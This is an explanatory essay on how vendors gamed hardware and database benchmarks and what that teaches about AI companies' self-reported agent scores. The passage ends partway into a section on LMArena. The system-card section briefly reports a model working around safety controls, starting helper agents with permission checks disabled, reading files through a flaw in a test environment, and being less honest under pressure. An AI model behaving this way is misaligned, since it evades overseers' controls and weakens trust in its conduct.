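# What hardware and database benchmark scandals teach about trusting AI companies' own agent test results

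## What a benchmark score claims and who reports it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. In the 1980s, computer and database companies advertised their products with benchmark scores they had produced themselves, and journalists, market researchers and customers stopped believing them. Over the following decade, the industry responded with common rules, published test records, auditors and penalties. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are now in a comparable position. They publish most of the scores that others use to judge their agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some of these scores measure what the agents can do, and others measure whether they are safe.

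A company that publishes a benchmark score claims that a particular system performed that well under particular conditions. It also invites buyers to expect about the same performance. Engineers use the term "system under test" for everything whose performance the score describes. For a database, that includes the hardware as well as the software. For an agent, it includes the model, its settings and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A self-reported result is a score that the product's maker both produced and published.

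### The Remote Labor Index in November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the model as an upgrade for demanding technical work. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists results on fourteen benchmarks. It reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), compared with 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra from the rival developer OpenAI, 21.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 17.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

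The index measures how often an agent can do a paid freelance job as well as the professional who did it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, created it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they collected 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, the professional's finished work and a record of how long it took and what it cost. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633. One brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another asks for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care firm.

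A benchmark's grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an agent completed a task. In RLI, three trained people independently compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate, which is the figure in Anthropic's table, is the share of projects that pass. A rate of 41.3% corresponds to 99 of 240 projects, and GPT-6 Astra's 20.8% corresponds to 50.

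A gap of 49 projects is too large to be luck. If the projects are a random sample of such work, the sampling error on the higher score is about six percentage points either way. The half-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a single project. The number of projects scored is also unclear. Scale Labs states that it scores agents only on the 230 projects it keeps private, so that developers cannot train on them by accident, but the percentages on its leaderboard and in Anthropic's table fit whole numbers of projects out of 240. The other ten projects are public and could move a score by four points at most.

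The conditions of the test matter more. When the index appeared in October 2025, with a best score of 2.5%, Scale Labs allowed each agent up to $30 of computing per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the setup changed for a later round. The testers ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the scaffolds that working programmers use, and gave every agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. They also added a critic, a separate agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. They raised the budget to $50 per project, and to $150 for Claude Fable 5 because its higher prices would otherwise have cut its work short. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, compared with 4.2% for the previous leader, an older Claude model in an older scaffold.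 Some of that rise came from the model and some from the scaffold and the budget, but the published scores do not show how much each contributed.

The RLI row of Anthropic's table gives one condition for Fable 5.2, which is that it ran at "high effort", a setting for how much computation the model spends on reasoning. Scores in the table otherwise reflect each model's highest available setting, so Fable 5.2 apparently did not run at its maximum. Anthropic refers readers to the system card, the long technical document it releases with each model, for the rest of the method. The table does not show which scaffold each agent had, how much money it could spend, or whether GPT-6 Astra worked under the same terms.

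Anthropic also doesn't state in the table who graded the work. Scale Labs runs the human grading for the index and invites enquiries from anyone who wants a model evaluated, so the 41.3% may well come from independent graders. This matters because a different grader can change the result a lot. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. Its researchers tuned the judge on four older models until its pass rate matched the human graders' 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's where people had passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a buyer relying on its pass rates would have overestimated how much work the agent could take over by a factor of two or three.

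Three of the scores under "Fable 5.2" in the table are Mythos 5.2 scores, and Anthropic labels them as such. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. An ordinary customer therefore cannot buy the performance those three scores show. Fable's safeguards pass many flagged requests to an older Claude model, which answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, an older model stepped in on about 8% of the tasks in the firm's index. Other evaluators, who tested Fable 5 through the API, got refusals unless they switched the fallback on. They had to choose between testing the model alone and testing the product a customer would use. Both choices are defensible, but they give different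 scores. Few RLI projects are likely to trigger these safeguards, so the effect on the 41.3% is probably small.

It is even harder to tell from a table of scores what a buyer can expect. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave those two models and four others tasks from its own office, and that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. In an earlier round, the leading models earned about 65% of the available marks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are: many benchmarks compare a model with earlier models rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test. The first two problems largely don't apply to RLI, because professionals set its standard and people grade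 the work. But its makers left out jobs that require talking to the client, which is a large part of most freelance work, so Epoch's result and Anthropic's can both be accurate.

### Why database figures came from the vendors

Buyers of database software had similar questions in the early 1980s. To try to answer them, David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin wrote a benchmark for relational databases, programs that store data in tables and answer queries about it. The Wisconsin benchmark measured basic operations, such as selecting records, joining two tables and updating entries, on an artificially generated database. The researchers ran it on commercial products, and their 1983 results caused a controversy.

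DeWitt and Levine recall in *Not just correct, but correct and fast* (2008) that every database vendor except IBM responded by adding a licence term that forbade benchmarking. The industry named it the "DeWitt clause". From then on, published results had to come from the vendors themselves. A quarter of a century later, all the major vendors except IBM still required customers to get permission before publishing a benchmark result.

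AI agents are more open to inspection in this respect, because anyone who pays for access to Fable 5.2 can test it, as Epoch did. Restricted access can still have the effect of a DeWitt clause, whatever the motive. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from public release because of the risk of misuse, so independent evaluators could not test it as they tested Fable 5.

### TP1 and DebitCredit

Vendors in this period competed mainly over transaction processing, which means handling many small updates as they happen, such as withdrawals from cash machines. The best-known test of it originated with a large bank that wanted to put 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts online in the early 1970s. The bank asked suppliers for 100 transactions a second, with 95% of responses in under one second. A test modelled on this workload circulated inside IBM under the code name TP1 and then became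 public.

By the mid-1980s vendors were basing their performance claims on TP1. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), an insider's history of the body that later took over database benchmarking, describes two main flaws. Vendors ran TP1 in batch mode, feeding transactions directly to the database with no network, no terminals and no pauses while a customer thinks. A real bank's computer spends part of its capacity on those things, so the figures came out too high. The test was also loosely defined and nobody supervised its use, so two vendors could both report a TP1 score but have measured different things.

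Jim Gray, a database researcher at the computer maker Tandem, proposed a stricter version in the trade magazine *Datamation* on 1 April 1985. The article was called "A Measure of Transaction Processing Power". Gray wrote most of it but signed it "Anon et al.", partly as a joke and partly to protect contributors at vendors who had given him results. He credited 24 people, 14 of whom worked for vendors. His test, DebitCredit, put the terminals and the network back in. It repeats a single transaction, a deposit or withdrawal at a bank counter:

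1. The system reads a message from the teller's terminal.
2. It reads the customer's account record and updates the balance.
3. It adds a line to a history file, which holds the last 90 days of transactions.
4. It reads and updates the teller's record.
5. It reads and updates the branch's record.
6. It sends a reply to the terminal.
7. It commits the transaction, which makes all the changes permanent together.

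The score is the number of these transactions that the system completes per second (tps), provided that 95% of them take less than a second. Gray also required testers to state the five-year cost of the whole system, because vendors had been quoting the price of only part of the equipment used to set a record. He specified what the system had to do and let vendors choose the hardware and software.

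His most important rule tied the size of the database to the speed that the vendor claimed. For each transaction per second, the bank in the test had to have 10 branches, 100 tellers and 100,000 customer accounts.

| Claimed speed | Branches | Tellers | Customer accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tps | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 100 tps | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1,000 tps | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 million |

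The rule stopped vendors from shrinking the database to fit in the computer's main memory. Memory is far faster than disk, so a system that never had to fetch an account from disk could reach speeds that no bank with millions of customers would see. Computers of the time typically had two to four megabytes of memory. Four megabytes spread over 10 million accounts is less than half a byte each, so the account records had to stay on disk, although the much smaller branch and teller tables could fit in memory. Because the required database grew in proportion to the claimed speed, vendors with slow products could still take part using a smaller bank, and the benchmark stayed usable as machines improved.

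*Datamation* printed results for five commercial systems under invented names. They ranged from "Lean and Mean", the best, which reached 400 transactions per second (tps) at $40,000 per tps, to "Funny", the worst, which reached 1 tps at $400,000 per tps. Every vendor could recognise its own product, and DeWitt and Levine suspect most customers could too.

Gray did not believe the last part of a score's claim, that a buyer can expect the same performance. In 1985 he already knew that customers who repeated a vendor's test never matched the vendor's speed, either because the vendor had used a specially tuned version of the product or because its engineers were better at setting it up. In 1991 he called a salesperson's figure "a guarantee that the product will never exceed the quoted performance".

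### From DebitCredit to the Transaction Processing Performance Council

Commentators praised DebitCredit, and vendors quickly began using it to compete with each other, but Gray had published the rules without an organisation to enforce them. Shanley writes that between 1985 and 1988 vendors often deleted key requirements to improve their results, and published what were in effect their own interpretations of DebitCredit alongside the old TP1 figures. They had an incentive to do so. Without the terminals and the network, DebitCredit is nearly the same test as TP1, and a vendor that left them out could report a higher speed and a lower system price than a rival that followed Gray's article.

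Many vendors felt that their competitors' inflated claims were destroying the credibility of everyone's figures, including honest ones, so they had a reason to accept common rules. Omri Serlin, a market analyst who had followed the dispute for years, persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) on 10 August 1988. Gray had encouraged him and represented Tandem on the council for its first year. According to the TPC, two of its founding principles came from a DebitCredit test that Gray ran at Tandem in 1987, for which the company published a full account of the setup and hired an independent auditor.

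People close to the TPC wrote most of this history, and they had reason to make the years before the TPC look bad. But DeWitt, whose own benchmark Gray had set out to replace, gives much the same account.

The council published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. It kept Gray's transaction, relaxed the response-time limit to two seconds for 90% of transactions, and required ten simulated terminals for every transaction per second (tps). Testers also had to show that the system could sustain its speed and keep its data correct after a failure, and to publish all their test data. The first result, in July 1990, was 33 tps, and the highest ever was 3,692, about 111 times as much. Shanley concedes that real systems did not improve that much. Hardware and software got much faster, and vendors removed bottlenecks that the test had exposed, but scores also rose because the first entrants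 had barely tuned their systems and later ones had learned from each other how to run the test well. The common rules made scores comparable, but the rise in scores was not a direct measure of progress. After a dispute over an Oracle database feature in 1993, the council required checks by certified auditors.

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), another vendor consortium from the late 1980s, played a similar role for processors. Its best-known benchmarks time a computer on a set of real programs, so a score reflects both the processor and the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions.

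### What a system card reports

AI developers publish their test results mainly in system cards, which contain two kinds of claim. A capability claim is that an agent can do something, usually with a success rate. A safety claim is that an agent will not cause some harm, because it lacks the ability, tends not to behave that way, or would be stopped by safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 makes many capability and safety claims over about 200 pages. It reports that the models outperform their predecessors on most of the tests in areas such as software engineering, computer use and professional work. It also reports that, when Anthropic monitored its internal use, the model worked around safety controls or started helper agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic rates the risk that the model will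 automate AI research as low because it judges the model to be still far less capable than the company's human researchers.

That last argument uses a capability result as evidence of safety, so the developer benefits from a low score. Database vendors always wanted a high score. An AI company also wants one when it is selling an agent for software work, but not when the question is whether the agent is capable enough to require more expensive safeguards.

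Anthropic ran most of the tests in the card. Its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' publications or public leaderboards, and sometimes from Anthropic's own runs. A single row of a comparison can therefore combine results from several testers, each with its own scaffold and budget. DebitCredit's users faced a similar situation in 1987. Anthropic discloses more than vendors did then, including unfavorable findings. The card reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in an outside partner's test environment to read files it should not have reached, and that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

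System cards also include work by outsiders. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had ten business days of access and used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. METR took no payment and drafted the summary for the system card. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final version. METR states that it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess its alignment (whether its behaviour fits its developers' intentions). The safety claims on those points are based on other evidence, much of it from Anthropic itself.

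Some safety claims also lack a published pass mark like DebitCredit's, which counted a transaction rate only if 95% of responses came within a second. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card for the newer 5.2 models. He agrees with Anthropic that they fall short of the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but complains that nobody outside it can tell what score would have crossed that threshold. As he reads it, Anthropic gathers many results and then makes a judgement. He thinks the judgement is usually good, but disputes the one on automated AI research.

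## Products tuned to the test: the database and processor cases

A benchmark special is a product feature that raises a benchmark score without comparable benefit in real use. Vendors tune their products to the tests that buyers look at, and much of that work is legitimate. If an engineer finds a bottleneck while running TPC-A and removes it, the database gets faster for every bank that uses it. Code that helps only with TPC-A also raises the score but doesn't help the banks, and buyers can't tell from the published score which kind of change raised it.

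Four disputes between 1989 and 2024 forced SPEC and the TPC to say where legitimate tuning ends. In the disputes over SPEC's matrix300 program and the TPC-D database benchmark, the vendors' techniques were useful to customers and the benchmarks were flawed. SPEC ruled against Intel's compiler, but nobody ruled on the dispute over Oracle's database.

### Matrix300 and the ninefold speed-up

SPEC released its first suite in October 1989. It had ten programs, most of which people used in everyday work, such as a C compiler and a circuit simulator. To score a computer, testers timed each program and divided the time it took on an older machine, the VAX-11/780, by the new time. A ratio of 50 meant the computer ran the program fifty times as fast as the VAX. The overall score, the SPECmark, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios (the tenth root of their product).

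One of the ten programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices, which are grids of numbers. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, reports that a single line of code took up 99% of its running time. This made the program easy to target, and several companies bought or developed compiler technology to speed it up. In late 1991, SPEC published results for an IBM workstation, the Powerstation 550, with two different compilers. The enhanced compiler had almost no effect on eight of the ten programs, but it made matrix300 more than nine times as fast. The workstation now ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the VAX, but its ratios on the other programs were between about 30 and 140, so buyers had little reason to expect a ratio near 700 on their own software.

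The compiler used a technique called cache blocking. A processor has a small, fast memory, the cache, and a much larger and slower main memory. To multiply two 300 by 300 matrices, a program combines every row of one with every column of the other, so it needs each number 300 times. If it works through whole rows and columns in order, the cache fills up and discards numbers that the program will soon need again, and the processor waits while they come back from main memory. A compiler that uses blocking divides the matrices into tiles small enough for the cache and reorders the work so that the program finishes with one set of tiles before it moves to the next. The answer is the same, but the processor goes to main memory far less often. SPEC had chosen matrix300 partly to exercise the memory system, and after blocking the program barely did so.

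A ninefold gain on one program raises the SPECmark by about 25% if the other nine programs run no faster, because the SPECmark is the geometric mean of ten ratios and the tenth root of nine is about 1.25. The effect is smaller when more programs share the score. *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, Case's article in the trade journal *Microprocessor Report*, put the gain on matrix300 at "five or more", so the table shows both figures.

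| Score | Programs | Rise from a fivefold gain on one program | Rise from a ninefold gain on one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point score, 1989 suite | 6 | 31% | 44% |
| SPECmark, 1989 suite | 10 | 17% | 25% |
| Floating-point score, 1992 suite | 14 | 12% | 17% |

The IBM machine's actual gain was somewhat larger, because blocking also helped a second program, nasa7. The testers had switched on special compiler options for those two programs only.

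Case did not consider any of this cheating. He called cache blocking an important advance in compilers and "legitimate and beneficial in many environments". Scientists and engineers often multiply matrices, and blocking helps their programs too. He objected that matrix300 had too much weight in the score, so the SPECmark overstated how much blocking would help a typical buyer.

SPEC agreed that matrix300 should be removed and left it out of the suites it released in January 1992. SPEC also dropped it because its input numbers were written into the program itself, so an aggressive compiler could in principle work out most of the answer before the program ran. SPEC moved the input data for all its programs into separate files, which a compiler can't see in advance, and doubled the number of programs to twenty. Other programs in the new suites still multiply matrices, so blocking still raises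 scores, but by less.

The floating-point score of another IBM workstation, the POWERstation 560, was 40% lower on the new suite than on the old one. The score of Sun's SPARCstation 2 was 17% lower. These drops can't be attributed to matrix300 alone, because nine of the fourteen floating-point programs were new. But vendors noticed the difference, and many kept quoting scores from the 1989 suite months after its replacement appeared.

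### Oracle's discrete transactions

In April 1993, the Standish Group, a Massachusetts consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database solely to raise its TPC-A scores. The option processed short, simple updates faster, and TPC-A consisted entirely of such updates. The Standish Group called the option a benchmark special that a typical customer would not use, and said that Oracle had "violated the spirit of the TPC". The dispute led the TPC to require certified auditors.

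Oracle vehemently rejected the charge. It replied that it had followed the letter of the specification, which mentioned neither benchmark specials nor the spirit of the TPC. Shanley, writing as a TPC official, concedes that Oracle had some justification. The rules required vendors to test commercially available software, and the option was part of the product that Oracle sold. This requirement was a weak safeguard, because a vendor could hide a component in a large product, switch it on only for TPC tests, and still comply.

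The press faulted the benchmark as well as the company. In May 1993 the trade paper *Network World* ran a headline saying that Oracle's option discredited TPC-A. In September 1993 the council passed Clause 0.2, which prohibits benchmark specials, and the clause took effect for TPC-A and its sister benchmark TPC-B in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test discrete transactions against the new clause, and by October 1994 it had withdrawn all its results.

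The TPC never formally decided whether the option was a benchmark special. Oracle's withdrawal is weak evidence that it did not expect to win, because it may simply have thought that ageing TPC-A scores were not worth defending in public. The council had already approved a more demanding benchmark, TPC-C, in 1992. The case against the option also depends on the claim that customers would not use it, and the published history contains no figures on how many did.

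### TPC-D and answers prepared in advance

A few years later, the TPC faced a technique that customers clearly did want. TPC-D, its benchmark for decision support, measured how fast a database could answer broad business questions, such as how much revenue a company would have gained by dropping certain discounts. To answer one, a database may have to read a large part of its records. The benchmark had 17 such queries and up to three terabytes of data. It was supposed to represent ad hoc querying, in which users ask questions that nobody has prepared for, but the specification listed the queries, so vendors knew all of them in advance.

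By 1998 vendors could use that knowledge to create materialized views, which are tables of results that the database works out beforehand and stores. An administrator who expects questions about revenue, for instance, can have the system add up sales by country and month while it loads the data. When a user later asks for a country's annual revenue, the database uses the stored table to add up twelve numbers instead of millions of sales records. The user writes the same query as before and doesn't need to know that the table exists. ESJ's *Hardware OEMs Release TPC Benchmarks Based on Shiloh* (1999) reported that the technology radically improved performance on TPC-D.

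The arithmetic is part of the reason. One of TPC-D's two main scores, like the SPECmark, was based on a geometric mean. TPC-D's was taken over the times for the 17 queries and two updates. If a vendor makes one query a hundred times faster, that score rises by about 27%. Blocking had helped two of SPEC's ten programs, but a vendor that knows every query can prepare for all of them. A hundredfold gain on all 17 would raise the score about sixtyfold, even if the updates ran no faster.

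The issue became a public quarrel in November 1998, when Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, offered $1 million to anyone who could show that Microsoft's SQL Server 7.0 ran one TPC-D query at even 1% of Oracle's speed. According to ESJ's *A Benchmark Battle Broadens* (1999), the challenge was to complete Query 5 on one terabyte of data in less than two hours. Oracle's own time was 71.5 seconds, so running at 1% of that speed would take one hour and 59 minutes. In *All's Fair?* (1999), Otey objected that Oracle had made the contest unfair by choosing a benchmark that suited its materialized views.

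Microsoft responded in March 1999. ITPro Today's *Microsoft meets Oracle $1 million challenge* gives its time as 1.075 seconds, about 67 times faster than Oracle's. Microsoft (1999) presented this as a solution to "the same business problem" at less than a sixteenth of the cost. No server of the time could read close to a terabyte in one second, so Microsoft must also have prepared most of the answer in advance. IBM had also beaten Oracle's time by then, running its DB2 database on 32 linked machines. A buyer could learn very little from these figures about how any of the three products would handle a new question.

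Poess and Floyd write in *New TPC Benchmarks for Decision Support and Web Commerce* that TPC-D "was conquered" at the end of 1998, and Nambiar and Poess report in *The Making of TPC-DS* that the TPC considered it "effectively broken". Even so, the TPC did not treat materialized views as a benchmark special. Shanley (1999) explains in *TPC Benchmark Status May, 1999* that the TPC had come to see TPC-D as one benchmark for two kinds of work. Some companies run the same reports repeatedly, and for them storing the answers is good engineering. Others ask new questions, often prompted by the standard reports, and they cannot store those answers in advance.

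In 1999 the council therefore replaced TPC-D with two benchmarks that used the same database and 22 queries. TPC-R represented regular reporting and permitted materialized views. TPC-H represented ad hoc questions and prohibited materialized views, allowing only simple indexes, which help a database find records but don't contain the answers. Both benchmarks used the same scoring method, but the council warned against comparing results across the two.

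The prohibition was harder to write than to agree on. The TPC (1999) acknowledged that in July 1999 its TPC-H subcommittee was still trying to remove ambiguities from the text, which seemed to permit stored structures that would defeat its purpose. Because the 22 queries were public, the test could only imitate ad hoc use. Nambiar and Poess, who worked for Hewlett-Packard and Oracle, wrote in 2006 that engineers could still tune their software to the few known queries and "artificially increase performance". The planned successor, TPC-DS, had 99 queries with randomly chosen values.

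Vendors preferred TPC-H, publishing 16 results for it by September 2000 and only two for TPC-R, which the council retired in January 2006. Stored answers were useful to customers, but once every vendor could use them, vendors apparently had little left to compete over.

### Intel's compiler and 523.xalancbmk

SPEC's best-known recent case concerns SPEC CPU 2017, a suite of 43 processor benchmarks. One of its programs, Xalan, converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. SPEC uses two versions of it. The first, 523.xalancbmk, measures how much work a computer gets through when it runs many copies at once, and the second, 623.xalancbmk, measures how fast it finishes a single copy. Each version counts toward a separate score based on ten programs.

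In early 2024 SPEC began adding a note to published results obtained with certain versions of Intel's compiler. It had ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform an optimisation that was useful only in narrow circumstances. SPEC left the existing results online with the note but refused to publish new ones that used the optimisation. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) first reported the notes, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* later put the number of affected results at more than 2,600, most of them for computers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server chips.

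A record from SPEC (2022) shows how well the optimisation was hidden. The computer maker xFusion tested a server with two Xeon Platinum 8480+ chips in December 2022 and scored 961. Its report lists the memory, the firmware, the compiler version and every compiler option. But the optimisation options for Xalan are the same as those for the suite's other three C++ programs, and nothing in them points to special treatment. In the matrix300 case, a careful reader could see that the testers had set special options for two programs. Here Intel had built the change into the compiler, and xFusion may not have known about it. The result stood for about a year before SPEC added the note.

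The effect on the scores was modest. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* cites estimates by the technology site Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall score by about 4% when many copies run and 9% when a single copy runs. Each score is a geometric mean of ten programs, so if only Xalan sped up, it would have to run about 48% faster to raise the mean by 4%, and about 2.4 times as fast to raise it by 9%. If the 4% estimate holds for xFusion's server, it would have scored about 924 without the optimisation, and its Xalan ratio would have been about 1,180 instead of 1,740.

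ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* offers a rough check. It compares a fourth-generation Xeon, tested with the old compiler, to a slightly faster fifth-generation chip, tested with a newer compiler that lacks the optimisation. The newer chip wins on nine of the ten programs but is clearly slower on Xalan. The site concludes that Intel's overall gain from the optimisation was a single-digit percentage. Because the chips and servers differ, the comparison is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

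Intel told TechRadar that it respected the committee's ruling and was focused on performance in customers' real work. It had already removed the optimisation by version 2023.2.3 of the compiler, before SPEC added the notes. SPEC's note doesn't describe the optimisation in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have helped any other program. The ruling also doesn't establish intent. A reader of ServeTheHome pointed out that developers run the same test programs before each release of a compiler and can end up tuning it to them unintentionally. Either way, a buyer who relied on the Xalan score would have expected too much of the processor.

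### Two definitions of a benchmark special

The TPC and SPEC both prohibit benchmark specials, but the TPC identifies them mainly by looking at evidence about customers, while SPEC looks mainly at code.

Clause 0.2 of the TPC-C specification (TPC, 2010) requires everything in the tested system to be generally available, relevant to the market that the benchmark represents, and something that a significant number of users in that market could plausibly adopt. It also prohibits anything whose main purpose is to improve TPC results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". The ban covers prices as well as technology, so a vendor can't offer a discount that exists only to improve its score for value.

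The council considers eight questions in each case, and no single answer is decisive. It doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt, only a "clear preponderance" of the evidence, meaning the greater weight, that the feature is a benchmark special. Most of the questions concern how the vendor sells the feature and whether anyone uses it. A vendor has a good defence if it has documented the feature, promoted it and sold it to several customers, and a weak one if the feature is poorly integrated, needs unusual expertise and comes with advice not to use it.

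SPEC's current rules are for SPEC CPU 2026, a suite of 52 benchmarks that SPEC (2026) released in May. They define a special as a performance method that is "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" in a way that would not reasonably apply to parts of real programs that other people wrote independently. For compilers, a method means a single optimisation, so a vendor can't defend a bad one by bundling it with good ones. SPEC applies four tests:

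- **Test A** identifies a special. A method fails if it recognises a SPEC program by something like its name or file path, if the compiler contains parts of the program's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation.
- **Test B** clears a method. It must work on part of at least one independently written, real program and make it more than 1.75% faster. Testers compare the median of ten runs with the method switched on and the median with it switched off.
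- **Test C** lists signs of a special, such as conditions so specific that a real program would hardly ever meet them.
- **Test D** lists signs of a legitimate method. For example, it helps very different pieces of code, or the developers of an open-source compiler have accepted it.

Tests A and B are objective, and meeting only one of them normally decides the matter. If a method meets both or neither, SPEC uses the judgements in C and D, so a method that falls short of 1.75% is not automatically a special. The SPEC CPU committee, which includes Intel and its rival AMD, can also review borderline cases.

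The 1.75% threshold is close to the random variation between runs. In xFusion's report, three runs of leela, a program that plays the board game Go, took 533, 534 and 545 seconds on the same server, a spread of about 2%. But the median of ten runs varies much less than a single run, so a real gain of 1.75% should usually be detectable.

Intel's optimisation shows how the tests would work together. SPEC ruled on it under the older rules for CPU 2017, but its finding that the compiler used advance knowledge of the benchmark's code and data closely matches Test A. Under the 2026 rules, Intel could respond by identifying another program that the optimisation speeds up by 2%. That alone would not clear it, because the optimisation would then meet both A and B, and the committee would have to weigh C and D.

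### Matrix300 under both definitions

Neither definition existed when compiler makers targeted matrix300, and Clause 0.2 was written for databases. But applying both definitions to matrix300 clarifies the difference between a benchmark special and a bad benchmark.

| Question in Clause 0.2 | Answer for cache blocking on matrix300 |
|---|---|
| Is it available, documented and supported? | Probably. One well-known version was KAP, a tool from the company Kuck & Associates. |
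| Do restrictions limit its use outside the benchmark? | Not seriously. It works on many programs that process matrices. |
| Does it fit poorly into the larger product? | To some extent. KAP processed the program before the compiler did. |
| Does it exploit the benchmark's limits in a way that would not carry over to real use? | Partly. Few real programs spend 99% of their time on one line, but many multiply matrices. |
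| Does the vendor discourage its use? | There is no sign of it. |
| Does it require unusual expertise? | To some extent. Testers set special options for two programs. |
| Is its pricing unusual? | There is no sign of it. |
| Do customers in that market use it? | Probably. Case considered it beneficial in many environments. |

On balance, the evidence favors the vendors. Blocking would count as legitimate, even though it produced a ratio that almost no customer would see.

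SPEC's tests lead to the same answer more quickly. Nothing suggests that the compilers recognised matrix300 by name or contained its code, so Test A probably does not apply. The special options don't change that, because SPEC lets testers experiment to find the best ones. But SPEC now has a "peak" score, for which testers may choose options for each program, and a "base" score, for which they must use one common set. Options used for only two programs would be acceptable only in peak.

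Test B requires one real program to gain more than 1.75%, and blocking would almost certainly pass. Nasa7 would not count as that program because it is itself a SPEC benchmark, although Test D does accept gains on other programs in the suite. Eight of the ten programs gained nothing, but that does not affect the result.

Both definitions therefore leave a gap, because they depend on whether a method has some use outside the benchmark but not on whether its gain there is close to its gain on the benchmark. A compiler that runs a test program nine times as fast and one real program 2% faster could pass Test B. Banning such a method would be harsh, because the customer with that program does benefit. But the score would still mislead everyone else, and only a change to the benchmark can fix that. SPEC made such a change when it dropped matrix300, and the TPC did when it split TPC-D.

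### The 111-fold rise in TPC-A scores

Scores can also rise faster than real performance even when vendors add no features built only for the test. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* notes that compiler developers may still optimise for SPEC's programs within the rules, and that results improve most just after a new suite appears. The same had happened with TPC-A, where the top score rose from 33 to 3,692 transactions per second.

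Only some of the four causes that Shanley names benefited customers. A bank that bought a later system got faster hardware and repaired software. But vendors published barely tuned first entries for bragging rights, which makes the rise in scores look larger than the improvement in the products. A vendor can also raise its score without changing its product by learning to run the test better. Shanley doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

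Much of the 111-fold increase in the top score came from testing a more expensive system, according to prices in the TPC's records. The first system cost about $840,000, or $25,500 per tps. The record holder cost about $18 million, or $4,873 per tps. The total price rose 21-fold, while performance per dollar improved about fivefold. On TPC-B, which used the same transaction without the terminals and the network, the top score rose only about 20-fold, from 103 to 2,025 tps, but the best price per tps fell by a factor of 16, from $4,167 to $254.

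## Agents tuned to the test

An engineer can find a compiler optimisation, read its code and remove it, but an AI model has no comparable component. Training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time and mixes what the model learns from one set of examples with everything else it learns. When a model's benchmark score rises, even its developer often can't say which examples were responsible.

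Developers can still tune an agent to a test, deliberately or not, in four ways:

- The training data includes the test's tasks or answers. Researchers call this contamination.
- The developer trains the model on new tasks that resemble the test.
- The developer writes a scaffold that suits one benchmark.
- The developer submits a special version of the model for ranking and releases a different one.

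The older rules settle some of these cases. The TPC requires vendors to test a product that customers can get, so it would reject a special version that they can't. SPEC forbids a compiler that contains parts of a benchmark's code or data, and a contaminated model is similar. A scaffold is ordinary software, so SPEC could examine one much as it examines a compiler.

Training on similar tasks is harder to judge, because developers also use it to make models better at real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best where software can check the answers, and most coding benchmarks consist of such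 tasks. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a company's announcement of a coding benchmark, also recommends using the benchmark's format for training. Like cache blocking, this kind of training can help customers but raise the benchmark score far more.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

The website LMArena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings on a scale like chess's Elo scale, where a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their contests. A developer can learn what voters like, even though there is no answer key to leak.

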